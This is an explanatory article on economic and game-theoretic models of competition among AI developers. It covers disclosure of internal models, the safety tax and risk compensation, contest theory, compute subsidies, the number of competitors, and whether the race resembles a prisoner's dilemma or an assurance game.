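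This evidence shows that the gap exists, but not how large it is at each company or who is ahead internally. The race between companies is closest to the private-information case, because each company knows its own unreleased models but sees only what its rivals choose to reveal. The match is imperfect because a released model shows the least that a rival can do. A company that treats this minimum as the rival's true level will overestimate its own lead, while one that tries to allow for hidden models may imagine a close competitor that does not exist. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress also makes it harder for rivals to hold each other to a slower pace.

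Companies sometimes disclose information about unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). The law requires less disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify what they must reveal about the models themselves. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), an unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment could also let some internal systems escape the rules entirely.

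Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a company to make a new model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a waiting period before such use, initially 60 to 90 days, and Patel would add the public release. Rivals would then have a much better idea of each other's position. If the race models are right, this would calm a leader with a large lead but could alarm one that discovered a close competitor.

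Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in some disclosures. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish only general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators, or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. Regulators could then see how close the race was without revealing this to the companies.

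## Does making AI safer always cost speed?

The safety-performance tradeoff is the rate at which extra safety slows a system's development or lowers its performance. In the 2013 model, that rate is one for one. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a worst case in which making a system safe removes all of its performance, so developers can choose only between an unsafe system and none. Christiano distinguishes between developers being willing to accept the tax and researchers reducing it.

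On a graph of performance against safety, the frontier is the line showing the best performance that anyone knows how to achieve at each level of safety. It slopes down because riskier choices allow better performance. A developer that accepts a higher safety tax moves along the line to a point with more safety and lower performance. A safety discovery moves the line outward, so the developer can have more safety, more performance, or some of both.

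This picture assumes that developers choose the precautions that give the most safety for what they sacrifice. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff may instead choose the precautions that satisfy those groups, so a better safety method might go unused.

### Risk compensation

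Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Suppose two racers hold back from a fast but dangerous design, and a discovery makes that design less likely to fail. Holding back now avoids less danger but still reduces a racer's chance of winning by the same amount, so each moves towards the faster design. When one moves, the other's chance of winning falls, which gives it another reason to follow. The risk stays the same if the racers use the whole safety gain to improve performance, and rises if they go beyond that.

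*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that this can happen even without a rival. Outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and then a single lab chooses a capability level C. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab and success is worth C + k, where k is the value of a world without the AI. As C increases, the value of success rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of success falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops where these rates are equal, at C = S − k.

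Suppose k is 1 and the lab gains nothing from raising C above 3.

| Safety work S | Capability the lab chooses | Risk if capability had stayed at 1 | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 22% | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 12% | 31% |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 raises the risk from 39% to 53%, because the lab triples its capability. Doubling it again lowers the risk to 31%, because the lab has already reached its limit and can't use the added safety to increase capability further. Aircraft safety followed a similar pattern. Few people would have flown in planes as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more flying and more crashes. Once planes were in wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight.

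Risk compensation therefore matters most when safety concerns keep developers from doing much of what they otherwise could. A commenter on the essay objected that AI companies were showing little restraint. The author mostly agreed but expected restraint to grow as systems became more powerful and dangerous. By late 2026, companies had held back some models on safety grounds.

A partial offset is more likely than a net increase in risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model of competing developers, calls a net increase highly unlikely in practice. In that model, risk rises overall only if a discovery helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Gan also finds that when safety research becomes more productive, labs race faster but the risk still falls.

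### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, lets racers wait for a technology to become safer. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level, or none. Its most advanced version is the most likely to win but also the most dangerous. Older versions are safer because the state understands them better. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. The race ends when one state succeeds or causes a disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, but both get −1 if there is a disaster.

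In a simplified case, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, while an immediate attempt has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If e is the laggard's enmity, waiting is worth −e and the attempt is worth −0.1 − 0.5e, so it gambles if e is above 0.2. If the chance of winning is only 5% and the chance of disaster is still 10%, it gambles only if e is above about 0.67. A laggard is therefore dangerous when its enmity is high and it is just capable enough to win by cutting corners.

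If such a laggard catches up, the shared risk can fall, because the laggard can then deploy the same version with a better understanding of it. In one of the paper's examples, this reduces the chance of disaster per attempt from 11% to 1%. But if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it deploys nothing while it is behind, and catching up raises the risk by giving it a reason to start. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a smaller gap only ever made the leader less careful, because a team could not learn to build the same system more safely.

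Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders may do better by reducing enmity than by helping laggards catch up, since lower enmity never increases the risk in their model.

The model also produces a striking case of risk compensation. Suppose one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. Solving the model with the paper's other values gives these results:

| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most advanced version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
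|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait, and deploy an older version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most advanced version at once | 17% |
| 10% | Both deploy their most advanced version at once | 11% |

An improvement from 22% to 16% makes the race about four times as dangerous, but further progress reduces the danger. The jump is so abrupt partly because the states choose among only a few versions, so they cannot take just slightly more risk. At higher enmity, states are more likely to be using their riskiest versions already, so safety research is more likely to reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to help, or concentrate on making less powerful versions safer.

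### Cheaper computing power

A government or chip supplier could also influence a race through the price of computing power, or compute. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each lab buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Its performance is p = B·X_p^β, and its chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

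s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Odds of 4, for example, mean an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the lab's spending is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. θ is the size of the safety tax. If θ is positive, a more powerful system is harder to make safe.

If a lab doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 83% when θ = 0.5. When θ = 1.5, it falls to 77%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Cheaper compute or a subsidy to one lab can therefore make a race either safer or more dangerous.

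| Policy | When it makes the race safer |
|---|---|
| Raise the price of compute for identical labs | θ is above α/β |
| Give one lab a very large subsidy | Disasters are costly to the labs, and the subsidised lab values performance only for winning |
| Subsidise the more productive lab instead of its rival | θ is high enough; if only the winner can cause a disaster, θ above −1 is enough |
| Subsidise the lab that thinks safety is harder instead of its rival | Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the labs' beliefs differ greatly |

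A very large subsidy works because rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured lab can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. The last two rows compare ways of giving a subsidy, but giving no subsidy can be safer still, for example when θ is very high.

Helping the more cautious lab can also backfire. If the labs differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the less worried one. That lab then feels less pressure to skimp on safety, while its cautious rival is reluctant to do so to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically over many parameter values but did not prove them, and nobody has measured θ for a real race.

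### When safety helps a racer win

If θ is negative, better performance and safety go together. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Reliability, liability and customers' trust could also link performance to safety in other AI products.

A small change to the 2013 model shows how the trade-off between safety and speed affects a race. Suppose each point of safety lowers a team's score by λ points instead of one. When no team knows any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level becomes μ/(λen). With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, it is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.67 when λ is 0.75, and 1 when λ is 0.5. Teams can therefore take full precautions even when safety still lowers their scores. If safety raises the score, so that λ is negative, cutting corners makes a team less likely to win and reduces the value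 of winning. Every team then chooses full safety, however many rivals it has and however much it dislikes them.

This version has no risk compensation. When λ falls from 1 to 0.5, each team still gives up half a point of performance but gets twice as much safety in return. This is because the discovery helps carefully built systems most and does nothing for a system built without precautions. *Notes on risk compensation* similarly recommends safety work that does more for moderately capable systems than for the most capable ones.

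Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the commercial case in more detail. Several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots, use the same provider's AI model and lose reputation or are fined when it causes accidents. Safety investment lowers a firm's costs and lets it take business from its rivals, so the firms invest more than the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's formulas give an investment about 53% above that amount for five firms with moderately similar products (γ = 0.5) and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles.

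The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety and may invest too little, because it earns money from safety only through the fees it negotiates, which capture part of the benefit. Companies racing to build advanced AI are closer to the provider's position than to the travel agencies'. In the model, fines for accidents increase safety investment, but very strict rules can make firms stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

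Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, where the commercial argument for safety is much weaker. A customer who suffers from a chatbot's errors can switch to another company or sue, but neither is possible after a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A precaution against a rare disaster may also add nothing to a product's everyday value. Some work reduces both everyday errors and catastrophic risk, since an AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful and less likely to do something disastrous against its users' wishes. Containment, long testing periods and decisions not to deploy benefit customers less.

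### What alignment training costs

Experiments on language models have measured one part of the safety tax, the effect of safety training on reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests, using either short, direct refusals or examples with long chains of reasoning.

| Training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
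|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Examples with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safer model reasoned worse, as we would expect if making a model safer greatly reduced its performance. But both results came from simple training methods, and later work found better ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the loss in reasoning to training examples that differ from how the model itself reasons. Rewriting the examples to match the model's reasoning improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with ordinary training, while maintaining safety.

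In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevented safety training from weakening general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Training changes a model in many small steps. Their method removes the part of each safety step that would make reasoning worse, and trains the model on reasoning problems at the same time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, argues against assuming that safety training must make a model less useful.

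These results are good evidence that the loss of reasoning ability from making a model safer is not fixed, but they concern harmful requests and benchmark scores. They do not measure how long a company must delay a powerful system to find out whether it is safe, which is closer to the tradeoff between safety and speed in a race model. A method that leaves reasoning intact can still take months to develop and test.

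Better reasoning doesn't reliably make a model safer either. Huang and colleagues found that the reasoning training their model received before the experiment had raised its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), two strong reasoning models did significantly worse on safety tasks than models trained to reason about safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, but also that later training could weaken a model's safety. Capability and safety can support each other when developers train for both, but a company that pursues only capability cannot count on getting safety as well.

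## How do the size of the prize and the number of competitors change the risk?

Racers give up safety to win a prize, so how much they give up should depend on the prize's value and the number of competitors. Economists study this in contest theory, which covers competitions where everyone spends resources to improve their chance of a prize and the losers don't get their spending back. In a contest nobody owns the prize yet, whereas much of economics, as Corchón points out in *The theory of contests*, looks at people who trade things they already own.

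### How much racers spend

The best-known contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In it, a racer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a racer that supplies 30% of the effort wins 30% of the time.

Suppose the prize is worth V and each unit of effort costs 1. A racer that spends x while its rivals together spend Y expects Vx/(x + Y) − x. One more unit raises its chance of winning by about Y/(x + Y)², so it keeps adding effort until VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n racers are alike, Y is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

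x = (n − 1)V/n²

| Racers | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |

Hartley (2001) proves that contestants' total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of contestants grows. The proof allows contestants to differ, but it assumes that extra effort brings diminishing returns and that its effect has an upper limit.

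Effort rises in proportion to the prize, measured as the gap between what the winner and the losers receive. If every loser were guaranteed half of V, each racer would exert half as much effort. Racers respond to what they believe the prize is worth, so overestimating it increases effort as much as a real increase would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated.

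Tullock's contest model does not include a catastrophe, but it shows why the effect of the number of racers is hard to judge. Adding racers raises total effort but lowers each racer's effort. A crowded race could therefore be more dangerous if the danger depends on total effort, but less dangerous if it depends on the most reckless racer.

### When a small lead decides everything

A more general version of the formula raises each racer's effort to a power R, which measures how decisive differences in effort are. A racer that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 67% of the time if R is 1, 80% if R is 2 and 99.9% if R is 10. Equilibrium effort is R times as large as before, up to a limit. With two racers, the limit is R = 2, where their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Above that, the formula gives a total greater than the prize is worth, and each racer would rather quit.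 Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, show that the game still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each racer picks its effort at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing its strategy.

The logit form, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use for two states, replaces x^R with e^(mx), so the odds depend on the gap between racers instead of the ratio. Under Tullock's rule, spending 20 against 10 gives the same odds as spending 2 against 1. Under the logit rule, each extra unit of lead multiplies the odds of winning by e^m, where m is the sensitivity parameter. With m = 0.5, a lead of 1 gives a 62% chance of winning and a lead of 10 gives 99%. The logit rule also gives some chance to a racer that makes no effort, while Tullock's gives it none against an active rival.

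If R or m is infinite, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins and everyone pays. No pair of fixed spending levels is an equilibrium. Suppose two racers both value the prize at 100. If one spends 40, the other will spend 41, and the first will then want to spend 42. Once spending nears 100, the racer who is behind does better to spend nothing. The other could then win by spending almost nothing, but that would give its rival a reason to spend slightly more.

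Mixed strategies solve the problem. Suppose one racer values the prize at 100 and a second values it at 60. The first spends a random amount between 0 and 60, with every amount equally likely. The second spends nothing with probability 1 − 60/100, or 40%, and otherwise chooses the same way as the first. If the second spends 30, it wins half the time, so its average winnings of 30 only cover its spending. On average the second makes no profit and the first makes 40. Together they spend 48 on average, whereas two racers who both valued the prize at 100 would spend 100. Rivals therefore spend the most when they value the prize equally. *The all-pay auction* (1996) extends the solution to more bidders. Adding a third racer who valued the prize at 100 to the equal pair would leave average total spending at 100, so the number of racers matters less here than under Tullock's rule.

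### Who enters the race?

In 2020, Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri applied this reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Every team in their model pays for its research, win or lose. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team wins with probability

ax/(b + x + y)

where a is the highest chance its technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. AGI is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, subject to not expecting a loss.

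A team can therefore keep investing until x + y reaches a/c − b, its competition coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient can raise total investment until any rival would lose money, so the others stay out. Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.1 for both teams, and a is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.3 for the weaker. Their coefficients are then 3 and 2, so the stronger team invests 3 and the weaker invests nothing. The table shows how the result changes.

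| Change | Investment | Chance that someone builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stronger team 3, weaker team 0 | 30% |
| The stronger team maximises profit instead | Stronger team 0.75, weaker team 1.25 | 22.5% |
| A second prize worth 0.5, which either team has up to a 40% chance of earning | Stronger team 5, weaker team 0 | 33% |
| A 50% tax on AGI | Stronger team 1, weaker team 0 | 20% |

A team that cares about profit invests less, which lets a weaker rival compete. A tax of 75% or more would make even the stronger team give up. A second prize, for a useful AI that falls short of AGI, increases investment because a team has to do research to earn it, but a payment that losers received automatically would reduce effort.

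Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments offer second prizes through public procurement. A government would buy advanced but not dominant AI, require developers to build in constraints, and encourage them to work together. Naudé and Dimitri also propose a tax that rises with how unfriendly the AGI is. Developers in their model do not choose how safe to be. The second prize makes AGI more likely and does not change who enters, so any safety benefit would have to come from the conditions attached to the contract. The tax targets safety more directly, but a government would have to measure friendliness before a disaster, and developers could move to a country without the tax.

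The prediction that only the best-placed team competes has not been very accurate. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes fierce competition among Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The prediction may fail because some of these companies care more about profit than about winning, or because they disagree about who is ahead.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

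*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) again treats safety as a choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a race of this kind as static, because firms choose the division only once.

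The main result is that fragmentation, or splitting the same total resources among more firms, moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, all the firms keep racing even though each expects to lose.

A simpler race than theirs reproduces these results and makes the reasons for them easier to see. Identical firms share a pool of resources equally. The fraction of its resources that a firm spends on speed is the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. Its chance of being first is its share of all the spending on speed. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if another firm wins safely, and −1 if any firm's AGI causes a catastrophe. If the whole pool went to speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 20% a year. Firms discount the future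 at 5% a year.

| Firms | Risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives | Value of its arrival to each firm | Risk if every firm had ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.63 | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.15 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −0.12 | 28% |

The critical size in this example is three firms. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the AGI is safe 75% of the time, so a firm's expected gain and expected loss are both 0.25. With five firms, each firm's chance of winning is too small to make up for the danger. Taking the wait for AGI into account, staying in the race is worth −0.06 to each firm. If one firm dropped out and the others carried on as before, its payoff would fall to −0.12, because it would still face the danger but could no longer win. All five would prefer that nobody raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "suicide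 region" for a similar situation, in which rivals deploy early although they expect a loss.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce risk below the critical size and increase it above. Below the critical size, firms want AGI to arrive, and they invest in speed partly to shorten the wait. When all firms have more resources, the wait is already short, so they put a larger share into safety. Above the critical size, firms dread AGI's arrival, and they hold back on speed partly to delay it. When all firms have more resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does. Holding back then delays it very little, so firms shift towards speed.

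A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI however many firms are competing, but it would make AGI safer on arrival only in a crowded race and more dangerous in a race with few firms. Wioletta Dziuda, in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining ones more support. Nobody has measured the critical size for the real industry, so a government could not easily tell whether the industry is above or below it.

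Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help, even though it adds a competitor, because a project that puts safety first leads its private rivals to be more careful too. A public project under pressure to beat a foreign one would lose that advantage.

The model could explain why companies warn about AI while spending billions to build it. A company that expects to lose from the race but would lose more by leaving it has a selfish reason to want a rule that binds all competitors. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, September 2026) describes this behavior among rival companies and warns that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Their statements fit the model, but they would also fit sincere concern for the public or a wish for rules that newcomers would find hard to meet.

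### Can more competitors make a race safer?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three economists, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness.

Each player in this model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and Tullock's function with a decisiveness of α determines each player's chance of winning. The technology causes a catastrophe if any player crosses a certain threshold, but nobody knows where that threshold is. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore gives up some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer. As a result, all players choose the same level, and the player that values winning most determines how safe that level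 can be.

If the danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1/(1 + n²(1 + π/n)/((n − 1)απ))

where π is the value of winning and a catastrophe costs 1. With two players and α = 3, raising π from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the probability from 7% to 12%. Adding players lowers it, because loosening slightly further does less to change who wins when there are many rivals. The harm a player would suffer in a catastrophe barely changes. In Polborn's words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die."

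The formula overstates this benefit because it only checks whether a player would gain from a tiny change. With five players, π = 0.1 and α = 30, it gives a risk of 32%. A player that then becomes 5% more reckless raises its chance of winning a safe contest from 20% to 52%, while the risk rises only to 34%. The player gains from this change, so 32% is not an equilibrium. The last column below uses Polborn's full condition, which also covers larger changes.

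| Players | Risk from the formula | Risk when no change of any size pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

Extra players still help, but much less. Complete recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, however many players there are.

The two approaches differ mainly in when a racer suffers from its own recklessness. In the simplified race between firms, as in the 2013 model, only the winner's AGI can cause a catastrophe, so a racer with more competitors is less likely to suffer from its own corner-cutting. In Polborn's model, a reckless player can destroy everyone whether or not it would have won, so it always faces the risk it creates.

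Polborn's assumption is more realistic if companies can cause a catastrophe while testing systems or using them internally. But Polborn's model also gives all players the same unknown threshold, so five equally reckless players are no more dangerous than one. If accidents were independent, two labs that each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would create a total risk of about 10%, and each of five labs would have to reduce its chance to about 2% to keep the total the same. Gan accounts for this by treating each lab as a separate source of risk. Labs can then become more careful as their number grows, but in Gan's calibrated cases the risk added by the extra labs outweighs that care, and the total rises. The claim that more competitors raise the total risk is therefore better supported than the claim that they make each company more reckless.

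### The case for fewer competitors

Most of the models support some consolidation, whether through mergers, a joint project or limits on entry. The safety gain depends on how many competitors remain. In the simplified race, going from five firms to three lowers the risk by about two percentage points, while going from two to one lowers it by about five. Under Tullock's rule, total effort falls from 80% of the prize to 67% when five firms become three, and from 50% to almost nothing when two become one. Removing the last rival reduces the risk most, but it also gives one organisation control of the technology.

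A monopolist might not be careful enough either. It has nobody to beat, but it still ignores harm to outsiders. Choi and colleagues show that a single company would choose the same time to deploy an AI as society would when the harm it does not pay for, divided by the harm it pays for, equals the benefit to consumers divided by its own profit. For example, if the company is liable for 20 of every 100 units of harm, consumers would have to gain four times as much as it earns in profit. If they gain less, it may deploy too early.

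In Choi and colleagues' model of two competing companies, rivalry can lead them to deploy AI too early or too late. Each company either deploys its AI at once or tests it first. Deploying early wins a larger share of the market and reveals to everyone whether the technology is safe. If the first-mover advantage is strong, both may deploy too soon. If testing reveals little and the companies' systems share the same flaws, each may wait for the other to take the risk, even when they would earn more in total if both deployed. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system without further harm, so companies could not learn from a rival's mistake in this way if it caused a catastrophe that ended the race.

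A market with few suppliers has its own dangers. If hospitals and banks all rely on one or two AI systems, a single fault could make them fail together. Incumbents are also hard to dislodge, and Choi and colleagues list three advantages that would protect them: data from users improves the product, better internal models speed up research on the next ones, and customers find it hard to replace an AI that has learned their habits. A government that approved a merger to improve safety might not be able to restore competition if the merged company became careless.

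Competition also pushes companies to do some things well, which in Tsoy's model include preventing ordinary accidents. A monopolist would face less of that pressure, and staff, customers and regulators would have no rival's safety record to compare with its own. A single developer could also use AI to dominate everyone else, which is the danger that advocates of openness want to avoid.

Mergers within one country would also leave its foreign rivals in the race. For instance, combining the leading American companies could turn a contest among several firms into one between two national projects, the worst case in Polborn's model.

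Choi and colleagues looked at reports on AI markets by the competition authorities of Britain, France, Portugal and Japan, and found that none had systematically examined how competition affects safety. They suggest that the authorities may regard safety as outside their remit, or may want to help domestic companies compete internationally. Choi and colleagues recommend making companies liable for more of the harm they cause, reducing the advantage of deploying first and, where that is not enough, regulating deployment directly. They do not recommend a monopoly.

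## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma, and what if the racers disagree about the danger?

People who favour racing usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while many of their critics describe it as an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Two equal racers can be in either game, depending on how much they mind losing and how dangerous they think racing is.

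### Which game do two equal racers play?

Suppose two racers each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning later. If only one races, it finishes first, and the chance of catastrophe is q. If both race, their chances of winning are even again, but the chance of catastrophe is p. Each racer's expected payoffs are then as follows.

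| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 − e/2 | (1 − q)(1 − e) |
| Race | 1 − q | (1 − p)(1 − e/2) |

If the rival pauses, racing turns an even chance of winning into a certain lead, so racing is the better choice when q is below e/2. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when (1 − p)(1 − e/2) is greater than (1 − q)(1 − e). The next table applies these conditions to three beliefs about the danger, with an enmity of 0.4.

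| Believed risk | Rival pauses: race or pause | Rival races: race or pause | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 10%, p = 15% | 0.90 or 0.80 | 0.68 or 0.54 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| q = 25%, p = 30% | 0.75 or 0.80 | 0.56 or 0.45 | Assurance game |
| q = 30%, p = 50% | 0.70 or 0.80 | 0.40 or 0.42 | Pausing is always better |

A racer is better off pausing while its rival races only if joining in would add a lot of danger, however dangerous the race already is. If the risk is the same with one racer as with two (p = q), staying out gives up the chance of winning without reducing the risk. At an enmity of 0.4, staying out is better only if joining would cut the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by more than a quarter.

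The table also assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than a rival's success at full enmity. If a catastrophe is worth −C, racing against a pausing rival is better than pausing only if q is below e/(2(1 + C)). With e = 0.4, that limit falls from 20% to 10% when C is 1 and to 5% when C is 3. Someone who considers a catastrophe unlikely can therefore still be in an assurance game.

### The argument over which game is real

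*Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case rests on four assumptions: that someone can build AGI soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that a faster programme would bring AGI's benefits sooner and give safety researchers more advanced systems to study. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by Sarah Kreps on how faster development could improve strategic stability.

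"Against racing to AGI" starts with a prisoner's dilemma and revises its payoffs in stages. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for one player | Case for racing | After counting the dangers of a joint race | After doubting the decisive advantage | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
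| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers include loss of control, misuse and preventive war, and better technical safety methods would not remove all of them. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. The leader may not gain a decisive advantage, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and laggards can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence.

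Counting the dangers of a joint race still leaves a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for a joint pause, 1 for a joint race and 0 for pausing alone. If the racers doubt that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage, it ties with a joint pause, and the gains from cooperation are needed to break the tie and produce an assurance game. A simpler argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming those gains. Racing alone is also dangerous, and subtracting that danger from its payoff of 4 could bring it below 3.

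Katzke and Futerman (2024) take this approach in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Given these premises, they argue, a race would threaten states' survival through war and loss of control. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a formula for the dividing line. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. Both lose c if either has accelerated. A country that keeps to a normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

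(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in an assurance game if c is larger. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 20%, the left side is 1.8, so a joint slow pace is stable only if the danger costs each country more than 1.8. The cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so no country in this model ever holds back alone.

In another version, the countries pick a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose c is only 1, so that the temptation to accelerate exceeds the danger by 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a slow pace is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the slow pace must earn at least 0.8 more, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

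*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* objects that the RAND formula describes countries that have not yet started to race. The paper's own result, that a shared danger does not affect the decision, applies when a rival will race regardless. Both results appear in the payoff table for equal racers. The danger determines what a racer should do if its rival pauses, but if p equals q, it has no effect on what the racer should do if its rival races. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the rival has already decided to race.

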